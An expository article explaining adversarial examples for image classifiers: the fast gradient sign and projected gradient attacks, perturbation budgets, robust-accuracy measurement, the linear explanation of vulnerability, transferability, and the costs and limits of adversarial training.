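# Fast gradient sign and projected gradient attacks on neural networks, and the cost of adversarial training

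## What an adversarial example is and how it is measured

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. In their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a picture of a pig that an image classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They then add a faint pattern, scaled by a factor of 0.005, and the same classifier labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a human.

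Two ways of computing such patterns became standard tests of neural networks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the model's gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on the altered inputs these attacks produce. This gives partial protection, but it requires more computation and data, and the network loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

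### One loss, two gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a list of brightness values, and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. The probabilities depend on many adjustable parameters, called weights and usually written $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on image $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

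Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and the training program moves every weight a small way in the opposite direction. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, describe an attack as a very similar calculation with the roles swapped. The attacker holds θ fixed and looks for a change δ to the image that makes the loss as large as possible:

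$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The relevant derivative is now the input gradient, which has one entry for every brightness value in the image. If an entry is +2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the weight gradient in training, computes the input gradient too, so an attacker with a copy of the network gets it cheaply.

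The goal of standard training is only a low average loss on images drawn from the same source as the training set. This goal doesn't cover the image with the highest loss near each photograph, and Mądry and colleagues conclude that nobody should be very surprised when a network does badly on such images.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

Without some limit on δ the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace the pig with a real airliner. Researchers usually set the limit with a norm, a measure of the size of δ. Two norms cover nearly all the work on images:

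- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the perturbation may have. The images within ε of the original form a ball around it. Under the ℓ∞ norm this ball is a box, because each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others.

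The same budget appears in papers on two scales. Digital images commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, as an integer from 0 to 255. Networks usually receive these values divided by 255, on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the first scale is therefore 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second.

Four collections of labelled images supply most of the measurements:

- MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits in grey, each 28×28 pixels, or 784 values.
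- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks; with three colour values per pixel, each image has 3,072 values.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, with only 600 images per class.
- ImageNet holds more than 14 million photographs of varying size, and most work uses a subset with 1,000 categories, often at 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values per image.

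*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, fixes the budget at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on the two CIFAR sets, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Far more of its entries use ℓ∞ than ℓ2. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at the ℓ∞ budget and 20 at the ℓ2 budget. Budgets on MNIST can be much larger. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) allowed changes of 0.25, about 64 brightness levels, because each pixel is more or less "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the altered digits easily.

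The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow different changes to an image. If an attacker moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget can move a single value by half its range, or every value by a little over 2/255. Each ball contains images that the other leaves out, so a score against one budget can't be used as a score against the other.

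Croce and colleagues follow convention and take their budgets from earlier literature, which chose them so that the correct label stays the same everywhere in the ball. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call such norm limits "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, because a real attacker may rotate an image or completely rewrite a malicious program as long as it still runs. They nevertheless defend the limits because a network that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, even though withstanding the small changes does not guarantee robustness to those attacks.

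### What the attacker wants and knows

The budget is part of what security researchers call a threat model. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the budget belongs under capabilities. The goal of an untargeted attack, such as the maximisation above, is to make the model output any wrong label, while the goal of a targeted attack is to make it output one particular wrong label.

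An attacker's method depends most on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs, perhaps with a cap on the number of queries. An attacker without gradients can also build adversarial examples against a substitute network and try them on the real target, which is called a transferred attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute (NIST, 2025), likewise treats white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability separately under evasion.

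Most robustness figures assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights, even though companies often keep their weights private. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

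### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. True robustness at budget ε is the share that it classifies correctly for every permitted δ, so an image counts as a failure if even one permitted δ causes a misclassification. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a CIFAR-10 network that had 94.78% clean accuracy after standard training but 0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

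Random trials will not reliably reveal such a gap. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Checking the whole ball is also impossible. With a budget of 8 levels each way, a brightness value away from the ends of the scale can take 17 settings, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted variants, a number with more than 3,700 digits. Cleverer exact methods are not practical for large networks either. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy in norm balls is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

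Reported robust accuracy is therefore the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack at a named budget. **This number is an upper bound on true robustness**, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Suppose one attack fools a model on 4,000 of 10,000 test images, which gives a robust accuracy of 60%. A second attack fools it on only 3,000, but 500 of those are images on which the first attack failed. Although the second attack is weaker overall, it lowers the bound to 55%. Further attacks can lower the bound again but cannot raise it, since one adversarial example is enough to show that the model is not robust on that image.

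A broader evaluation sometimes lowers a model's robust accuracy only slightly. In the RobustBench paper, the leading CIFAR-10 model scored 66.58% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and 66.56% when its developers' own, slightly broader evaluation was also counted, a difference of two images in 10,000. The drop can be large if the original attack used too few steps or a badly chosen step size, since either will make a fragile model look robust. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack and the budget are reported with it.

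Certified methods prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance of a given image. They give lower bounds on robustness, which Croce and colleagues describe as often far too low, so RobustBench leaves them out.

### The discovery of 2013

Carlini and colleagues trace research on inputs that deceive classifiers back to 2004. For deep networks the founding paper came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from an assumption that seemed safe: since a tiny change to a photograph does not change what it shows, an accurate network should give the same label to all the images very close to a correctly classified one. To test this, they took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

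$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $m$ is the number of values in the image. The last condition keeps every value within the valid brightness range. The attack is targeted, and it searches for the nearest adversarial example without a limit on the size of the perturbation.

The problem is hard to solve directly because the condition $f(x+r) = l$ is either true or false, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a weighted sum, $c\,|r| + L(x + r, l)$, where the loss is measured against the wrong label $l$ and falls as the network's output moves towards it. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the function curves. The constant $c$ sets how much the size of $r$ counts relative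 to the loss. Too large a value keeps $r$ so small that the label does not change, while too small a value makes $r$ larger than it needs to be. An outer search therefore reruns the optimiser with different values of $c$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the aim as finding the adversarial example at minimum distance. For a neural network the answer is only approximate, since the loss has many local minima.

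Attacks that look for the nearest adversarial example are still in use. If we know the smallest successful change for every test image, the robust accuracy at any ε is the share of test images that are classified correctly and whose smallest successful change exceeds ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses such attacks to estimate the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, while most evaluations give a single point on it.

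Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every image they tried, on every network they studied. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, they printed a set of randomly chosen photographs that the network labelled "ostrich" after small changes. The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, less than two brightness levels. On MNIST, adversarial changes reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. A small network got 0% of the digits right after adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, but 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable.

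They also found that the examples transfer between networks, though less often than later accounts might suggest. They split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained a network of the same design on each. Examples that always fooled the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, while random noise of that strength caused an error of only 2.7%. One plausible explanation is that the smallest adversarial examples lie just across the first network's decision boundary, and that the second network's boundary is close to the first but not identical.

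Szegedy and colleagues also made an early attempt at adversarial training in the same paper. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the MNIST training data. Test error on unaltered digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with a penalty on large weights and around 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They saw the gain only when they generated adversarial examples for the inner layers as well as the input, and they called the evidence preliminary.

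Adversarial training with L-BFGS is slow because adversarial examples become outdated as the weights change, so the training program has to keep making new ones, each with its own optimisation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed L-BFGS on a laptop without graphics acceleration. It took more than 2 and more than 4 seconds per image on two MNIST networks, and more than 7 and more than 50 seconds on two CIFAR-10 networks. Even at 7 seconds per image, one pass over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take about four days, and training takes many passes. Faster hardware would shorten this, but L-BFGS was also much slower than the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead, which took between 10 and 180 milliseconds per image on the same four networks. They judged adversarial training with L-BFGS "not practical at the time" because of the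 computationally demanding optimisation in its inner loop.

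## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why adversarial examples exist and a way to generate them quickly enough to train on, neither of which the L-BFGS experiments had provided. The explanation and the attack both rely on the approximation that the loss is almost linear in the pixel values close to a given image.

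### Deriving the attack

Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the input gradient at the original image. For a small change δ, the first-order approximation of the loss is

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g^\top \delta = L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $|\delta_i|$ at or below ε. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel value separately, so the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ without regard to the others. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the pixel value adds $\epsilon |g_i|$ to the loss. The whole perturbation and the loss increase it should produce are therefore

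$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g), \qquad g^\top \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1$$

For an image with only three values, an input gradient of (2, −0.5, 0.1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the attack adds (0.01, −0.01, 0.01). The predicted increase in the loss is 0.01 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.026. The third value moves as far as the first, even though it contributes only a twentieth as much to the increase, because an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each value separately.

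Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, reaches the same answer through Hölder's inequality, which gives $g^\top \delta \le \|\delta\|_\infty \|g\|_1$. No permitted δ can therefore raise the linearised loss by more than $\epsilon \|g\|_1$, and the sign step attains this bound. With an ℓ2 budget, the best step is instead $\epsilon g / \|g\|_2$, which points along the gradient and gives a predicted increase of $\epsilon \|g\|_2$. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives the general rule that the predicted increase is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ budget.

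The attacker runs the image through the network once, backpropagates once to get the gradient $g$, adds ε times the sign of $g$ to the image, and clips any values outside the valid brightness range. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts its sign, scaled by ε, instead. The attack has no constant $c$ to tune and no outer search, so it took milliseconds, while L-BFGS took seconds.

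### Why small changes add up

An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore argue that a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel value changes by less than that amount. Their linear argument shows how such small changes can still alter the answer.

Consider a model that computes a score $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the pixel values. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score to $w^\top x + w^\top \delta$. By the same reasoning as above, the largest shift within the budget comes from $\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(w)$, and its size is $\epsilon \|w\|_1$. If the image has $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the shift is $\epsilon m n$.

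An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight in a linear classifier has magnitude 0.05 and the attack can change each pixel by up to 0.25. Each pixel then shifts the score by at most 0.0125, but the attack gives all 784 shifts the same sign, so together they can add 9.8. If a logistic function converts the score into a probability, raising the score from −5 to 4.8 raises the probability from 0.7% to 99.2%.

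If the attacker still moves every pixel by 0.25 but chooses each direction by tossing a coin, about half the contributions are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, and the typical shift, measured by the standard deviation, is 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. The coin-toss perturbation has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size as the adversarial one, but its typical shift is 28 times smaller. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen a similar gap on MNIST.

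The aligned shift grows in proportion to $n$ and the random one only in proportion to √n, so the ratio between them is √n. Keeping the weights at 0.05 and ε at 0.25:

| Image | Values ($n$) | Aligned shift | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 9.8 | 0.35 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 38.4 | 0.69 | 55 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528 | 1,881.6 | 4.85 | 388 |

The absolute numbers depend on the assumption that weights stay the same size as images get larger. If the weights instead shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the random shift stays constant and the aligned shift grows with √n, so the ratio between them is the same as before. Whether a given shift changes the label also depends on how far the original score was from the decision boundary, which this calculation does not include.

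The argument so far does not depend on neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues extended it to deep networks by hypothesizing that these are "too linear" to resist such perturbations because they are designed to be easy to train. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Others use maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. Both kinds are linear over large stretches of their input, which makes them easier to train. Even networks with curved units, such as sigmoids, usually need careful tuning to keep those units in their nearly straight middle range.

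The linear explanation was close to the opposite of the earlier view. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit, and had suggested that they might be scattered among ordinary images as densely as the rational numbers are among the reals. Other researchers blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If nonlinearity were the cause, a linear model should have been much harder to fool than a deep network. But in the 2013 measurements, a purely linear classifier of MNIST digits got every training digit wrong at an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers.

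Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction by varying amounts and plotted a maxout network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and once the predicted label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, though the plot covers only one digit and one network. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted", but rival explanations followed, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported more nonlinearity along FGSM directions than along random ones.

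### Logistic regression, where the attack is exact

For a deep network the sign step is only as good as the linear approximation. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, it is the worst possible perturbation in the ball. With labels $y \in \{-1, 1\}$, the model gives class 1 the probability $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and its loss is

$$\zeta\big(-y(w^\top x + b)\big), \qquad \zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$$

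The margin $y(w^\top x + b)$ is positive when the model is right and large when it is also confident. The loss rises as the margin falls, so maximising the loss means minimising the margin. The margin is exactly linear in $x$, and $\delta = -\epsilon\, y \cdot \text{sign}(w)$ lowers it by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, the most that any permitted change can. The input gradient of the loss is a positive multiple of $-y\,w$ at every image, so FGSM always finds this $\delta$. The same $\delta$ is therefore optimal for every image of one class, and its negative is optimal for the other class.

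Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. The perturbation consists of the signs of the model's weights, and to a human it looks unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Because the worst case has a formula, adversarial training of this model needs no attack at all. Putting the worst δ into the loss gives

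$$\mathbb{E}\; \zeta\big(\epsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)\big)$$

(In the paper's version the label also multiplies the $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ term, which is right for class 1 but has the wrong sign for class −1.)

The formula resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the training loss to keep weights small, but here the term sits inside ζ. If an image has a margin of 10 and $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is 5, the loss is $\zeta(-5)$, or about 0.007, and the penalty has almost no effect. Weight decay, by contrast, keeps pushing the weights down however large the margins are. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) describe adversarial training geometrically as shifting the data relative to the loss function, and weight decay as rescaling it. Though weight decay is crude, they prefer it for its stability.

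Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25 for maxout networks on MNIST, while an L1 weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck above 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but didn't improve test accuracy. They think weight decay overestimates what an attacker can do to a network with several classes, because it treats each class score as if the attacker could perturb it independently, when a single δ has to work against all of them. They also warn that if a linear model can't reach good margins, the adversarial penalty never disappears and makes the fit worse.

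### What one step did to trained models

The table collects the paper's main white-box results. The confidence column gives the average probability that the model assigned to its wrong answers.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
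| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| MP-DBM, a generative model | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared pairs of MNIST digits from different classes to judge which norm suits such images, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The pair closest in ℓ∞ distance, a 4 and a 9, differed by 0.76 in at least one pixel, so balls of radius 0.25 around the two do not touch. He therefore recommends the ℓ∞ norm, which stops the attacker from concentrating the whole perturbation in a few pixels. Such a perturbation could erase a stroke or draw a new one, and so change which digit the image shows.

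The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is on a different scale. Preprocessing gave the images a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation and can't be converted into brightness levels by multiplying by 255.

For ImageNet, the paper shows a single photograph whose label changed at ε = 0.007, about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites FGSM error rates on ImageNet of about 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Even a step sixteen times longer still left roughly a third of the photographs correctly classified, as one would expect if the gradient at the original image is reliable only near that image.

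Two rows in the table report tests of other explanations that were current in 2014. One was that individual networks have random quirks, which would cancel out when several networks were combined. The ensemble of twelve did no better than a single network, and it still got 87.9% wrong when the attacker used the gradient of only one member. The other explanation was that a generative model would detect the altered images, because it learns what digits look like as well as how to label them. FGSM raised the MP-DBM's error from 0.88% on clean digits to 97.5%. Goodfellow and colleagues allow that other generative models might do better, but this result shows that being generative is not enough.

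The radial basis function (RBF) network is the exception. Its units respond to the distance between the input and a stored template, so their output fades in every direction away from the template, whereas the output of a linear unit keeps growing. The network still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. When the inputs were random noise, a maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of the images, the linear softmax classifier did so for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none. Both results fit the linear explanation, because a linear score becomes more extreme the further an input lies from the training data.

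RBF networks are not a practical remedy, however, because their units cannot handle ordinary variation in how an object appears. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with RBF and other quadratic units. Every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had high error on its training data.

### Why one model's examples fool another

Szegedy and colleagues had found that some adversarial examples transfer between models, which is hard to explain by quirks or overfitting. Under the linear account, an attacker doesn't need to hit a particular point, because any δ with a positive dot product with the target's input gradient raises the target's loss, provided that ε is large enough and the linear approximation holds. If two models have learned similar weights, a perturbation aligned with one model's gradient will be partly aligned with the other's.

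*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* later put this into a formula. If $\hat g$ is the input gradient of the attacker's substitute model and $g$ that of the target, an ℓ2 attack computed on the substitute raises the target's loss by about

$$\epsilon\, \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\, \|g\|_2 \cos(\hat g, g)$$

A transferred attack can't increase the target's loss by more than $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, the increase from a white-box attack. Transfer thus depends on how large the target's gradient is and how closely it aligns with the source model's gradient. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) confirmed, across nine attack methods and several network designs, that examples transfer better where the target's input gradient is larger.

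In high dimensions, a perturbation computed from a substitute model can shift the target's output much more than random signs would, even if the two models' weights are only partly aligned. In the MNIST calculation above, suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for only 60% of the pixels. The other 40% cancel two thirds of the shift from the matching pixels, leaving 1.96, a fifth of the full shift. This is still more than five times the typical shift from random signs.

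Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to explain why different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. They proposed that neural networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and that this classifier changes little when trained on different subsets of the data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier, which is linear, and a shallow RBF network, which is not. On the digits the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%.

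Much of that difference arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes overall. A fairer comparison counts only the digits that both models in a pair got wrong. By that measure, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network agreed with it 54.3%.

The gap of 30 points supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is still far above the 11% or so expected if two models chose at random among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, and conclude that the RBF network behaves in a partly linear way. Some of the agreement may also arise because certain digits look alike, so that almost any classifier tends to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. The experiment did not control for this. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute only "a significant proportion" of the shared mistakes to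 linear behaviour and leave the rest unexplained.

Results on ImageNet gave less support to the weight-alignment part of the account. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that the input gradients of five large networks were nearly at right angles to one another, yet untargeted examples still transferred between the networks. After a single step along one network's gradient, the other networks classified only 7–25% of the photographs correctly. The changes to the photographs were large, however, with a root mean square of about 23 brightness levels.

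### Training on FGSM examples

If linearity causes the problem, it may seem odd to expect training to fix it. Goodfellow and colleagues reply that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle represent a function that stays flat around each training image and still gives different images different labels. The universal approximation theorem guarantees this for a network with a hidden layer of sufficient size. Standard training just never asks for such a function, so they changed the training objective:

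$$\tilde L(\theta, x, y) = \alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

They set α to 0.5 in all experiments, so clean and adversarial images count equally. For each batch, the program computes the loss on the clean images, uses the input gradient to build new FGSM examples, computes the loss on those with the original labels, and updates the weights to reduce the average of the two losses. This takes roughly twice the computation of standard training. The CleverHans software library, described in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), used the same average for adversarial training. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues built the library so that researchers would test their models with identical versions of FGSM and other attacks.

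The derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it is defined, so differentiating the objective with respect to the weights treats the perturbation as fixed. The update therefore can't account for how the attack would change as the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother perturbations that avoid this limitation, such as the scaled gradient itself, but these improved test accuracy much less.

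With adversarial training, the error of a maxout network with dropout on the clean MNIST test set fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten digits in 10,000 that could be due to chance. A second experiment gives firmer evidence. Enlarging the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer without adversarial training made it overfit slightly and raised its error to 1.14%. With adversarial training, four runs of the larger network ended at 0.77% and one at 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. Some of this gain may come from a new stopping rule, which ended training when error on *adversarial* validation images stopped improving. The average was the best published result for methods that ignore the layout of the pixels, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

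The gain was not typical. Goodfellow wrote in his 2018 retrospective that adversarial examples had improved supervised learning "temporarily", and that the strongest defences since then tend to lower accuracy on clean inputs.

The effect on robustness was much larger. Error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though it is unclear from the text whether the 17.9% is for the smaller or the larger network. The adversarially trained network was still confident in its mistakes, at 81.4% on average.

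Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection against FGSM. A network trained with ±0.25 added at random to each pixel had 86.2% error under FGSM, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25 had 90.4%. The linear argument predicts this, because noise with random signs shifts a score very little, so training on it does little to prepare a network for the one direction in which all the small changes add up.

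Perturbing the hidden layers did not help the maxout networks, although Szegedy and colleagues had found it more useful than perturbing the input. Their networks used sigmoid units, whose outputs have an upper limit. Maxout units have no such limit, and training made the hidden values so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested transferred adversarial examples. Those made on the original network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained network, while those made on the trained network caused 40.9% error on the original. The 19.6% is surprising because it exceeds the 17.9% error from the white-box attack. If the loss is close to linear, an attack that uses the target's own gradient should do at least as well as one that uses another network's gradient. The most likely explanation is that the trained network's gradient had become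 unreliable for finding inputs it would misclassify, an early hint of gradient masking and of the failures that later appeared in one-step adversarial training.

All the attacks in these tests took a single step. The 17.9% error means 82.1% accuracy under FGSM, which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The paper contains no test with L-BFGS or any other iterative attack, which could have lowered that figure. According to Goodfellow, the model resisted the attack it was trained on, but other attacks that used more computation could break it.

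## Later tests of the linear explanation

The linear explanation makes three claims that can be true or false separately:

- A nearly linear response to the input is enough to produce adversarial examples.
- Trained networks do respond nearly linearly over the distance that an attack moves an image.
- This near-linearity is the main reason why adversarial examples exist.

FGSM's success on ordinary networks doesn't settle all three. The attack works whenever a step along the gradient's sign raises the loss enough, which could happen for reasons that have little to do with linearity.

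### The effect of input dimension

In the 2014 argument, the shift in a linear score grows in proportion to the number of input values, $d$, if the weights keep the same size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this rate to $\sqrt d$ in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Weights usually start out smaller in a layer with more inputs, because standard initialisation draws them with variance $1/d$ to keep the spread of a unit's output constant. A typical weight then has magnitude about $1/\sqrt d$, so the total shift over $d$ inputs grows as $\sqrt d$. A 224×224 ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the predicted shift at the same ε is 7 times as large.

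For nearly all common feedforward designs, including convolutional networks, they proved that the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grows as $\sqrt d$ at initialisation, where $d$ is the input dimension. To keep the change per pixel the same as images get larger, an ℓp budget has to grow as $d^{1/p}$. The predicted rise in the loss is then proportional to $d$ times the typical gradient entry for any $p$, so the result isn't limited to ℓ∞ attacks. Gradient entries would have to shrink as fast as $1/d$ to keep larger images from being more vulnerable, but standard initialisation shrinks them only as $1/\sqrt d$.

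The proof covers untrained networks, and the evidence for trained ones is experimental. The dependence on dimension persisted after both standard training and adversarial training with PGD, but it weakened and eventually vanished as regularisation increased. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy, but made gradients much larger and the networks much less robust.

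Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already objected that a growing shift in the score $w^\top x$ proves little by itself, since the score on the unaltered image may grow just as fast. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise to both versions. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest margin it can find, on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.6 on the small images and about 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was 0.164 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones, so having 51 times as many pixels made the digits hardly any easier to attack.

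These results are compatible. In a random network, the weights are unrelated to the image, so the ordinary contributions to the score mostly cancel while the adversarial ones add up. In the enlarged digits, neighbouring pixels are correlated, and so are the weights the SVM learns for them, so the ordinary contributions add up too. Tanay and Griffin had also regularised these SVMs more than was best for accuracy, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the dependence on dimension disappeared under strong regularisation. High dimension therefore makes a linear model fragile only if its weights poorly match the real differences between the classes.

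### Theorems about random networks

The clearest support for the claim that near-linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples comes from networks with random weights. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs) and inputs of $d$ values. They proved that, with high probability over the weights, a single gradient step from a given input changes the sign of the output, even though the step is roughly $\sqrt d$ times shorter than the input vector. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2% of the input's length, ignoring constants. The result holds even when the hidden layer has more than $d$ units, as long as the number of units is subexponential in $d$.

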